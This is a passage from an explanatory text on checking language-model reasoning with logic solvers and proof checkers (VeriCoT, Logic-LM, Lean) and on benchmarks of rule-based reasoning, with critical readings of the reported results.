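| 3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent → Qualifies(x) | age(x, 2023) < 21 and x lives with a parent → Qualifies(x) | Document |
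| 4. Charlie qualifies. | Qualifies(Charlie) | None | – |

At step 1 the list is empty, so nothing in it can entail the statement. The model finds the statement in the question and adds it to the list. At step 2 the list contains Charlie's year of birth but nothing about ages, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step follows.

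Step 3 states a narrower rule than the document does, but the document's rule entails it because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. Without the document's rule, step 3 would be unsupported. Step 4 needs no new premise, because Charlie is at most 18 and lives with his parent. If the chain had ended with "Charlie does not qualify", Z3 would have found a contradiction.

Feng and colleagues also say that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if step 2 claimed that Charlie is at most 15. By their own definitions, though, this false claim would be unsupported rather than contradictory, because the premise only limits his age to 18 or below, and a 14-year-old would satisfy both limits. To get a contradiction, the model would also need a lower limit, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth, minus one. Charlie would then have to be 17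 or 18.

### Three ways to fail

A published example of an unsupported step comes from a logic puzzle in ProofWriter. In the puzzle, the mouse eats the tiger, and if something eats the tiger, the tiger visits the mouse. The chain correctly concluded that the tiger visits the mouse, but it added that no other animal eats anything. The addition was false, since the rabbit eats the dog in the puzzle, but it counted as unsupported because the model hadn't listed that fact yet. The error type therefore depends partly on which facts the model has already collected.

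The example of a contradiction involves connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes. According to the source, they let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). The chain's conclusion was that large therapeutic molecules could pass through, but under a commonsense premise, such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

The untranslatable step, in a chain about a tax law question, was that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's logical language cannot express that something might be the case.

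All three chains passed after the model rewrote them using the error report. In the tax chain, the model dropped the remark, which wasn't needed. The new hemichannel chain relied on one type of channel that lets large molecules through, but it also classed that type as a hemichannel and kept the 1,000-dalton limit, so the conflict remains. Z3 doesn't report it because the formulas don't require a large molecule to exist, and they can all be true if none does.

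### Why most chains fail when most answers are right

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on ProofWriter, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law questions (SARA). A chain passes only if all its steps do. The figures for failing chains follow from the others:

| Test | Chains that pass | Correct answers, passing chains | Correct answers, failing chains | Correct answers, all chains |
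|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, passing chains were right far more often than failing ones, which supports the researchers' claim that passing strongly predicts a correct answer. On the biomedical questions, the gap is only about 4 points and, with about 86 passing chains, could easily be due to chance. On tax law, the gap is about 8 points, but only about 56 chains passed. On both of these tests, most of the failing chains still gave correct answers, so a user who discarded them all would lose more right answers than wrong ones.

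Pass rates are low partly because a single bad step fails the whole chain. If a chain has five steps that pass or fail independently, its pass rate is 15.2% even when each step passes about 69% of the time. A step can also be wrong without affecting the answer, as with the remark about which animals eat others.

Unsupported steps were the most common problem. Chains written in ordinary language leave out many of the premises they rely on, so few pass unless a search supplies the missing ones. When the researchers turned off this search, pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on the biomedical questions and 0.6% on tax law. A sound step can also fail because the search misses a premise that a person would find.

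Entailment is also a stricter standard than people normally apply. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) relabelled questions about real confidentiality agreements according to whether a clause strictly entails a statement. This changed 71 labels from "entailed" to "neutral" and only 14 from "neutral" to "entailed". For example, one clause says that the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This rules out using it for purposes not stated in the agreement only if we assume that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure.

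A lawyer might accept that assumption without comment. Even with written definitions, two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and they disagreed mostly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral. A failed check can therefore mean that the reasoning is wrong, that it relies on a reasonable but unstated assumption, or that the checker made a mistake.

### Using the verdict as feedback

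The error report can help a model revise its chain. Feng and colleagues gave Claude the formulas, premises and errors for each failing chain and asked it to try again. With feedback from the solver but not from the model that judges premises, the results changed as follows:

| Test | Chains that pass | Correct answers, passing chains | Correct answers, all chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
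| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

Many more chains passed, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The feedback mostly made the reasoning easier to verify. On ProofWriter, chains that passed only after revision were right about 78% of the time, compared with 94% for those that passed at the first attempt. Adding the premise judge's feedback made little difference. The paper reports an average gain in pass rate of 12.3 points, but this uses whichever version did better on each test, and neither version alone averages more than 11.6.

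VeriCoT can also select training data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,200 of Claude's chains. Training on verified chains gave 51.1% accuracy on ProofWriter and 79.7% on the biomedical questions, while training on randomly chosen chains gave 47.3% and 78.5%. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 47.5% and 77.4%. The ProofWriter questions were all true-or-false, so even 51.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

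Next, the researchers trained the model on about 900 pairs of chains, one that had passed and one that had failed, so that it would produce passing chains more often. Its pass rate rose by about 4 points on each test, while accuracy changed by less than 1 point. They built the pairs by taking questions that already had a passing chain and sampling new chains until enough had failed. The same question can therefore produce a passing chain on one run and a failing chain on another, though the paper doesn't report how often this happens. It also doesn't report how often the verdict changes when VeriCoT checks the same chain twice.

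VeriCoT waits for a complete chain, by which time one error may have led to others. In a 2026 successor, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step as soon as the model writes it. They give the step a score:

score = λ × premise score + (1 − λ) × logic score

The premise score is 1 if the premises are acceptable and don't conflict, and 0 otherwise. The logic score is 1 if the step follows from the premises, 0 if it is contradicted or untranslatable, and a fixed value in between if the solver can't decide. If that value is 0.4 and the two scores are weighted equally (λ = 0.5), an undecided step with acceptable premises scores 0.7, and a step that follows from an unacceptable premise scores 0.5. If the combined score is too low, the model gets the error report and rewrites the step.

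On the FOLIO problems, the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that failed verification fell from 75.6% to 27.8%, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.6%. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o-mini's share of failed steps fell from 37.5% to 23.8%, and its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9%. Some of the drop in failed steps is expected, because the method rewrites steps until they pass the same kind of check later used to count failures.

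### What the check leaves unproved

Z3 proves that one set of formulas follows from another. Whether the formulas mean the same as the original sentences depends on the language model that translated them. Suppose the model translates "under 21" as "21 or younger". All four steps about Charlie still pass and the answer is still right, but a 21-year-old would wrongly qualify.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common translation errors, such as reversing an "if-then" statement, writing "some" for "all" or swapping the two people in a relation. If a model swaps parent and child in both the premise and the step, the formulas still match and the error goes unnoticed. The study found that translations rarely distort the premises to make a conclusion provable, so ordinary mistakes are the greater concern.

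A translation can also pass without proving anything. In one step of the original chain for the mouse puzzle, the model concluded that the mouse is big because the tiger visits it and anything that visits the mouse makes it big. The model translated this as "if the tiger visits the mouse, and if any visitor makes the mouse big, then the mouse is big". That sentence is true even if the tiger never visits the mouse. The next two steps had the same form, so all three passed without establishing that the mouse is big or answering the puzzle's question, whether the mouse visits the rabbit. The revised chain did state the conclusion as a separate formula.

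The solver's verdict alone can't reveal such errors. In an example from *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a translation has "less than" where it should have "greater than", yet the solver gives the same verdict for both versions. The paper trains a second model to score translations against the original problem. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead uses Z3 to test whether the model's translation is equivalent to one from a fixed program that analyses grammar, so the comparison doesn't depend on a score from another language model.

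VeriCoT marks a step as failed if it can't translate it. Chen, Cao and Pan (2025), in another paper from the *LLMSR@XLLM25* workshop, also used Z3, which succeeded on about 72% of attempts. Their system treats a step as correct if the checker can't reach a conclusion, so a step may pass without being checked.

Added premises are the other weak point. The solver accepts any premise that doesn't conflict with the list, even "the sky is purple", and a premise that repeats a step will always entail it. In the tax example, the model added as common sense the premise that the section in question covers anyone who does agricultural labour. That is a claim about the law, and it nearly answers the question by itself.

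The premise judge is meant to catch such cases, but it is also a language model. It accepted 83.9% of the commonsense premises on tax law, 90.5% on ProofWriter and 93.0% on the biomedical questions. Its rejections don't seem to affect the published pass rates, which start from the same figures with and without the judge. A chain could therefore count as verified even if the judge had rejected one of its premises.

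## Handing the inference to a logic solver

VeriCoT has a solver check a chain of thought that a model has already written. A solver can also replace the chain, so that the model only translates the problem into formal logic and the solver works out the answer. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this pattern for several kinds of program, including theorem provers, planners and tools that search for a solution that meets a list of constraints. The model no longer has to choose the next useful step from all the valid ones, which is where the chains in PrOntoQA went wrong.

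### One problem in words and in logic

Here is the problem about Carl again, with a formal version of each line. The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then".

| In words | In logic |
|---|---|
| Ben is Ann's brother. | Brother(Ben, Ann) |
| Carl is Ben's son. | Son(Carl, Ben) |
| A brother's son is a nephew. | For all x, y and z: Brother(x, y) ∧ Son(z, x) → Nephew(z, y) |

The question is whether Nephew(Carl, Ann) is true. The solver can answer it by forward chaining, applying the rules to the known facts until it derives the statement or finds nothing new. Here it substitutes Ben for x, Ann for y and Carl for z. Each of the rule's two conditions now matches a fact, so the solver adds Nephew(Carl, Ann) to the known facts and returns "true".

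Z3 also returns "true", using the same entailment test as in VeriCoT. The answer would be "false" if the lines ruled out that Carl is her nephew, and "unknown" if they allowed both possibilities.

Neither procedure samples anything, so the same formal statements give the same answer every time.

### Two translations of the same sentence

The model still writes the translation one token at a time, so it can vary from run to run. "Carl is Ben's son" might become Son(Carl, Ben) on one run and HasSon(Ben, Carl) on the next. Both capture the sentence's meaning, but if the rule mentions only Son, the proof fails with the second version because nothing in the list connects HasSon with Son. The answer then changes from "true" to "unknown".

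*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of errors GPT-4 made when writing formulas. In a problem about eastern wild turkeys, GPT-4 should have defined being an eastern wild turkey as a property. Instead it wrote WildTurkey(eastern), which makes "eastern" the name of a particular turkey. The formula is valid on its own but doesn't fit the statements that follow. In a puzzle about order, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote Dan > Eve instead of Dan < Eve.

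A solver can't detect either mistake, because both formulas are grammatical. It does detect malformed formulas. When it finds one, Logic-LM, the system Pan and colleagues built, returns the error message to the model and prompts it for a new translation. On the FOLIO problems, these retries raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%. Among the translations that ran, the share with a correct answer fell from 80.4% to 79.9%, so the retries made more translations run without making them more accurate.

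### What Logic-LM gained in 2023

Logic-LM uses a different solver for each type of problem. These are the results for the 2023 version of GPT-4, without retries:

| Test | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Correct answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
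| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

The gains were about 12 points each on ProofWriter and on LogicalDeduction, a set of puzzles about the order of objects. Pan and colleagues report an average gain of 10.44% over chain of thought for GPT-4, but that figure averages relative improvements. The average gain in percentage points was 4.9, lowered by the solver version's 15.6-point loss on PrOntoQA. Every PrOntoQA translation ran in the solver, so the wrong answers probably came from valid formulas that misstated the problem.

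AR-LSAT consists of questions from the American law school admission test. Only a third of Logic-LM's translations of these questions ran. When a translation fails, Logic-LM uses ordinary chain of thought instead, so it answered most of the questions that way.

Pan and colleagues expected the solver to help most with long proofs, because the number of inferences a problem needs should not affect how hard its sentences are to translate. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought grew from 7.1% on questions that needed no inference to 39.4% on those with the deepest proofs.

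### Large searches and missing rules

The kind of problem also matters. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o on Zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. The largest puzzles have six houses and six kinds of feature. Each feature can fall on the houses in 720 orders, which makes 720 to the power of 6, or about 140 quadrillion, possible arrangements. (The paper multiplies 720 by 6 instead, which gives only 4,320.)

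On the hard puzzles, GPT-4o got 8.9% right with chain of thought and 62.1% right when it translated the clues into constraints for a Python solver. A solver can try an arrangement, find a conflict and back up millions of times without losing its place in the search. Even CodeLlama, a much weaker model with 13 billion parameters, solved 20.0% of the hard puzzles with a solver.

The results depended heavily on the translation prompt. Without a worked example, GPT-4o tended to write a program that solved the puzzle step by step, so it was still doing the reasoning itself. An example that turned each sentence into one constraint raised its average across all the puzzles from 38.1% to 71.7%.

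On EntailmentBank, however, where the model has to connect a conclusion to a set of facts in natural language, chain of thought scored 81.8% and the solver version 27.4%. These problems leave some linking rules unstated, and a solver can't use a rule that the translation omits. Part of the gap may also come from the prompt for this test, which had no worked example.

### Almost no gain on the standard tests

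Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with newer models. Each method had one attempt per question, with no retries and no voting. If a translation didn't run, the program picked an answer at random. Each cell gives the average accuracy over three runs, first with chain of thought and then with a solver:

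| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43% → 98.66% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.67% | +0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40% → 98.66% | 100% → 100% | 99.67% → 98.67% | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek's reasoner (R1) | 96.87% → 98.61% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.33% | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 98.60% → 98.66% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.56% | −0.13 |

The solver's 12-point gains of 2023 have disappeared because chain of thought now gets nearly everything right. Even the small gains on ProofWriter depend on the prompt, since the translation prompts included worked examples and the chain-of-thought prompts did not. When given examples, GPT-5 scored 99.57% with chain of thought, about a point higher than with the solver.

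Three of the models have the same solver score on ProofWriter, equivalent to 8 wrong answers out of 600. Perhaps all three got the same eight questions wrong because of a problem with the solver set-up or the answer key.

The repeated runs also give some evidence about how steady each method is. On ProofWriter, the standard deviation across runs was between 0.09 and 0.52 points with chain of thought and at most 0.08 with a solver. On LogicalDeduction, three of the four models scored 100% on every run with chain of thought, while their solver scores varied by 0.16 to 0.34 points, which is at most about one answer out of 300. These tests are too easy to show which method is steadier, and the paper doesn't report how many individual answers changed between runs.

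Results for smaller models were mixed:

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 90.2% → 95.0% | 95.6% → 97.6% | 86.3% → 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.5% → 88.8% | 98.8% → 89.6% | 89.0% → 80.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 98.8% → 45.0% | 99.6% → 59.0% | 98.0% → 74.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that medium-sized open models can match GPT-5 when a solver does the inference. This is roughly true of Qwen3 32B, but Gemma's scores are 10 to 19 points below GPT-5's. GPT-5 nano would have done far better without the solver. The two smallest versions of DeepSeek R1 produced almost no usable translations because they repeatedly tried to solve the problem in ordinary language instead of translating it.

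### Where the solver pulls ahead

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA stop at five steps. To test longer proofs, Wang and colleagues generated problems that need up to 17, with 300 problems in each of five groups. The possible answers were "true", "false" and "undetermined". The last two columns count only the problems whose correct answer is "true" or "false", and follow from the published scores for each answer:

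| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Solver | Solver's lead (points) | Chain of thought, true or false only | Solver, true or false only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 0.7 | 93% | 94% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 0.7 | 83% | 85% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 5.3 | 67% | 75% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 8.3 | 51% | 63% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 14.3 | 36% | 57% |

The solver version kept 76.7% of its accuracy from the shallowest group to the deepest, and chain of thought kept 62.2%. A 5-point lead on 300 problems could be chance, but a 14-point lead is more than three standard errors.

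The overall scores make both methods look better than they are. At 14 to 17 steps, chain of thought was right on 94% of the "undetermined" problems and the solver on 98%. But a method that fails to find a proof will tend to answer "undetermined" whether or not a proof exists. A translation with one missing link has the same effect, because the solver can't reach the conclusion. On problems where the statement could be proved or disproved, chain of thought was right about a third of the time and the solver a little over half.

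The solver version also got worse with depth, contrary to what Pan and colleagues had hoped. The solver's logic stayed sound, but longer problems gave the model more sentences to translate and more names to keep consistent. Translation errors add up over a long problem as reasoning errors do, but more slowly.

The paper doesn't name the model tested here. It was probably GPT-5, because the paper's error analysis uses GPT-5's chains on the same kind of problem. That analysis includes every error in the two shallowest groups, 15 and 34 respectively, while the scores above imply 14 and 30. These counts are close enough to suggest the same model on another run.

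The way the researchers made the problems could favour either the solver or chain of thought. Each problem started as formal logic, and a program then put it into English, so it should translate back fairly easily. Wang and colleagues therefore call the solver's lead an upper bound. They also had a language model answer each problem from the English text, and discarded the problem if this answer differed from the solver's. This filter removes badly worded problems, but also those that were too hard for the model, which should help chain of thought. Some model must have answered every remaining problem correctly at least once, yet chain of thought got only 59.3% of the deepest ones right. The researchers don't say which model did the filtering or explain this discrepancy.

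### Distractions and long lists of rules

Wang and colleagues added irrelevant material to the problems with 6 to 9 steps. Copies of existing facts and rules with other people's names made little difference. Chain of thought stayed between 80.3% and 84.0%, and the solver between 85.7% and 87.0%, with no trend as the number of copies grew.

Extra facts and rules that led to conclusions of their own reduced accuracy more. Between the smallest and largest amounts added, chain of thought fell from 83.0% to 77.0% and the solver from 86.7% to 83.7%. These side paths resemble the dead end where the chain about Alex got stuck. A solver may follow them too, but doing so only takes it a little more time.

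These differences are uncertain because each score seems to come from a single run. Chain of thought scored 78.7% on the same problems without distractions, lower than with a few distractions of either kind. Irrelevant sentences are unlikely to have helped, so scores probably vary by several points for other reasons. The solver's lead is more convincing than either trend because it appears at all ten settings.

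The number of rules had a stronger association with accuracy. On problems with at most six rules, chain of thought scored 89.0% and the solver 90.9%. On those with 12 to 31 rules, the scores were 65.1% and 75.7%. This is partly an effect of depth, because longer proofs need more rules. The solver's lead also grew with the number of negations, from 2.1 points to 7.4.

### Misread, invented or mistranslated

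Four language models sorted 169 of GPT-5's wrong answers by cause. They attributed 76% to faulty reasoning, such as an invalid inference or a misread premise, 18% to invented facts, and 6% to empty or incoherent output. Invented facts caused 8 of the 15 errors on the shallowest problems but only 2 of the 40 sampled from the deepest. At least three of the four models agreed on the cause in 88% of cases.

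In one ProofWriter problem, Claude Sonnet 4 had to say whether Bob is white. It correctly worked out that Bob is green, then assumed that a person has only one colour and answered "false". Nothing in the problem rules out two colours, so the correct answer is "unknown". A solver would make this assumption only if the translation contained it.

Another error could happen with either method. Five vehicles stand in order of age:

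- The tractor is the second-newest.
- The limousine is newer than the hatchback and older than the sedan.
- The minivan is newer than the sedan.

From oldest to newest, the order must be hatchback, limousine, sedan, tractor, minivan. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the limousine is older than the sedan, but in the next line wrote that it is newer. It then chose the hatchback as the second-oldest instead of the limousine. The paper also prints the hatchback as the correct answer, evidently by mistake. GPT-4 made the same kind of error when it wrote Dan > Eve for Logic-LM, and a solver can't correct a misreading that happens before it starts.

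On the standard tests, the main error with solvers was duplicate definition, where the model gives one property or relation two names, such as Son and HasSon. On the longer problems, the model also put the wrong people or things into a rule. Wang and colleagues don't count these errors, so we can't tell whether they are more or less common than errors in the chains.

### When long reasoning should give way to a tool

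Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, try to measure how many steps a model can take before it needs outside help. Their tasks require the model to track an exact state as it changes. In the main task, the model rearranges a list by swapping neighbours. For example, to turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, it swaps the first two numbers to get 1, 3, 2, then swaps the last two. That puzzle has a depth of 2, and the test goes up to a depth of 60.

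The horizon is the depth at which a model's accuracy falls to 50%. For the 12 models tested, it lies between 19 and 31 steps. The researchers propose that the chance of an error grows along the chain:

error rate at step d = a + b × d

For GPT-4o, they estimate a = 0.02 and b = 0.001, so the error rate is about 2% at the start and 4% by step 20. The chance of completing m steps without an error is then at most

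exp(−a × m − b × m(m + 1) / 2)

At m = 22 this comes to 50%. With a constant error rate of 2%, the model would not fall to 50% until about 34 steps. The formula matches GPT-4o's measured accuracy well, but the researchers chose a and b to fit those same measurements, so the match doesn't confirm the explanation behind it.

On puzzles deeper than 20 steps, the models scored 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact search program. The remaining errors came from the exchange between model and program, for example when a model copied the puzzle or the solution incorrectly. Telling the models the number of steps in the shortest solution added only 3.6 to 6.9 points, and encouraging them to reason for longer added about 1.

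The tool did better than the model alone at every depth, so the horizon is not the depth at which to switch to a tool, although its name suggests that. It is more useful as a measure of reliability, and it shrinks sharply as the required accuracy rises. For GPT-4o, the horizon is 22 steps if the model needs to be right half the time, but only between 2 and 3 if it needs to be right 95% of the time.

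Guo and colleagues attribute the horizon to the way models of this design process their own earlier text. The evidence for a fixed limit is thin. Training on ideal solutions added only 0.9 points, but they tried this on just one model, with 8 billion parameters. o3-mini had the longest horizon, 31 steps, ahead of the larger o3, and the researchers suggest that its way of reasoning may explain this. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so more effort might extend the horizon. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well get further.

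### Proofs that a computer checks

A language model can share the inference with a solver. In a system by Lin, Zheng and Chen (2026), one copy of the model translates the problem into a program, and the model then reasons with the program's output in its context.

In mathematics, the model often does the searching and a program does the checking. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Without the lines that introduce the names, the proof about Carl looks like this:

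```
fact1 : Brother ben ann
fact2 : Son carl ben
rule  : ∀ x y z, Brother x y → Son z x → Nephew z y

Nephew carl ann := rule ben ann carl fact1 fact2
```

The last line states the claim, followed by `:=` and its proof, which applies the rule to Ben, Ann and Carl using the two facts. Lean would reject the proof if it listed the facts in the wrong order, because they would not match the rule's conditions.

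With a checker like this, variation between runs does much less harm. A model can try many approaches in ordinary language, and most can fail, because one proof that passes is enough. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, but a checker can pick out a correct proof even if the model finds it only once in a thousand attempts.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how quickly a model's proof can now be put into Lean. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is that waves focus much less sharply at a typical moment than at the worst one. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs*, an article in Chinese, that an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and that the Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI published both the Lean proof and the one in ordinary language.

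When OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem passed the same kind of check, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That guarantee covers the formal statement, and Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that people still have to check what the statement says. Translations for a solver have the same weakness. Many experts can read the single statement of a famous conjecture, but a system that translates everyday questions produces new formulas each time, and usually nobody reads them.

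The check also covers only what someone has formalised. On October 6, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an internal model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes that not all of the results have Lean versions, and OpenAI warns in its description that some of those without one "could have issues".

A single paper can mix the two kinds of result. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also match the standard sphere in its finer, smooth structure. One exception is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted the proof that one exists. The six accompanying papers also state, among other things, that there are infinitely many exceptions, but the checked theorem covers only the one, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional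 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains.

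## When explicit rules help and when they do not

Like a solver or proof checker, a model that reasons from a rule book depends on the rules and facts someone gives it. The rules have to be correct and cover the case, and the model has to apply them.

### One rule at a time, and several together

Models handle single rules much better than combinations of them. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Rule Knowledge-Driven Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) covers fields such as emergency response, where records of past incidents are scarce but rule books are plentiful. The researchers generated 32,000 questions from about 1,000 expert-selected rules to build a benchmark called RULER, which tests whether a model can recall a rule, apply a single rule and combine several. The five models they tested could reliably recall and apply single rules, but their scores for combining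 rules levelled off at 5.4 out of 10. None of the five existing improvement methods they tried got past this level.

Their own method, RAMPS, raised the score to 7.7. It trains a second model to judge reasoning steps:

1. The first model searches through possible chains of thought, with the rules guiding which steps it tries. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, follows many paths to the end and spends more time on steps that have led to good results.
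2. A program extracts about 12,000 step-by-step solutions from these searches, without human labelling.
3. The second model learns from them to score each step by its advantage, which is roughly how much the step improves the chance of success. If 40% of continuations succeed before a step and 70% after it, the advantage is 0.3.
4. On a new question, the first model develops several partial chains side by side and continues those with the best scores.

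This helps the model choose the next step, which is where the chain about Alex went wrong. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because RAMPS develops several chains per question. *RuleReasoner* (Liu, Li and Zheng, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model on many kinds of rule-based task, adjusting the mix of tasks during training.

### When a rule goes missing

If a model relies on a rule, removing the rule should change its answer. Bao and Fu (2026), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, tested this on small puzzles. In a typical one, Anne is green or blue, and a series of rules leads from green to cold, rough, young and nice. Each puzzle has four true-or-false questions. These are the accuracies after different changes:

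| Change to the puzzle | BERT | Qwen2 1.5B | TinyLlama 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unneeded rule removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Needed rule removed | 29.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Contradictory fact added | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules rewritten using one law of logic | 99–100% | 95–100% | 100% |
| Rules rewritten using several laws | 100% | 64.5% | 99% |

Bao and Fu trained each of these models to output only "T" or "F", without a chain of thought, so the experiment can't show how a missing rule would affect chain-of-thought reasoning.

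The researchers describe the scores of about 25% as near chance, but guessing would score 50%. A model that kept giving its answers to the original puzzle would score exactly 25% if removing the rule changed three of the four correct answers, and 0% if the contradiction changed all four. The models had trained only on intact puzzles, including the original versions of 80 of the 100 that Bao and Fu altered. They had probably learned which answers usually go with such puzzles, without checking whether the rules supported them.

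### Rules from airlines, basketball and tax forms

Real regulations are longer than puzzle rules and full of special cases. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RuleArena*, collected 95 of them, covering American Airlines baggage fees, player transactions in the NBA basketball league and US income tax. They wrote 816 problems and put the relevant rule book into the prompt. The models reasoned step by step and made three main kinds of error:

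- **They overlooked a rule.** One bag was both too large, for a $30 fee, and too heavy, for a $200 fee. The airline charges only the higher of the two, but the model added them and got $230.
- **They confused similar rules.** A team below the NBA's salary limit could use an exception worth 5.678% of that limit. The model applied a similar exception for other teams, worth 9.12%.
- **They made arithmetic mistakes.** A model calculated 146,144 × 0.24 as 35,094.56 instead of 35,074.56.

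The models most often overlooked rules that apply only in certain situations, such as the rules for overweight bags. Adding irrelevant rules lowered accuracy significantly, while rewriting tables as "if-then" sentences hardly affected it. Having the models write Python programs to do the calculations helped considerably, but many answers were still wrong.

Missing one rule is enough to make an answer wrong. On the hardest airline problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 72% of the rules it needed and correctly applied 97% of those it used, but only 11% of its final answers were right.

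Newer models do much better on the tax problems. The best model of 2024, o1-preview, averaged about 40% without a worked example. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, report 80% for GPT-6 Luna, 70% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 65% for Gemma 4 31B, using the original answer key.

But current models still struggle when they have to gather the facts themselves. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) spread the facts of each case over several files, such as spreadsheets, logs and messages. It tested 11 models on 240 tasks in tax, public procurement, cybersecurity, software policy, databases and games. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 55.3 out of 100 when it had to find the relevant rules in the original documents, and 60.4 when it was given exactly the rules it needed and how they depend on one another. Across all 11 models, supplying the right rules added only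 3 to 10 points.

These scores give a wrong answer zero and a right answer between 0 and 100, depending on how well another language model rates the reasoning. The share of right answers may therefore be higher than the score.

Finding the right rule in a document is part of the difficulty, but most of the difficulty remains when the model has the rules. In one game task, a protective spell stops working after it triggers once. Qwen3.8 Flash found this rule but still treated the spell as active after it had triggered, so its later steps were wrong.

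When the models had to find the rules themselves, the average score was 76.5 on tasks with at most three rules and 23.6 on tasks with 14 or more. Other factors must matter too, because GPT-6.1 Sol, when given the rules, scored 86 on tax tasks and only 25 on database tasks, although they involved similar numbers of rules (12 and 14 on average). Models may know more about tax from their training, or the database files may be harder to interpret.

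### Which tasks suit step-by-step reasoning

Explicit rules help most on problems that have a complete set of rules, and so does chain-of-thought prompting. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons for *To CoT or not to CoT?* from 110 papers that tested models with and without a chain of thought. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

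The researchers found the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from items where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it has a natural, generally accepted formal system. "12 × 4" has one, but a question about where on a river you can hold a cup upright and catch water does not, even though most people would think of a waterfall. Zhu and colleagues set a similar condition for rule libraries, that a moderate number of rules must cover most questions. On symbolic problems, chain-of-thought reasoning helped mainly with carrying out a plan, such as solving an equation the model had already written down. A solver did this better, as it does on long proofs.

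These results are from 2024 and earlier, when most models reasoned at length only if prompted to. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking reasoning models to think step by step improved their answers only marginally and made them take 20% to 80% longer. For models without built-in reasoning, the same request modestly improved average performance but made the answers more variable.

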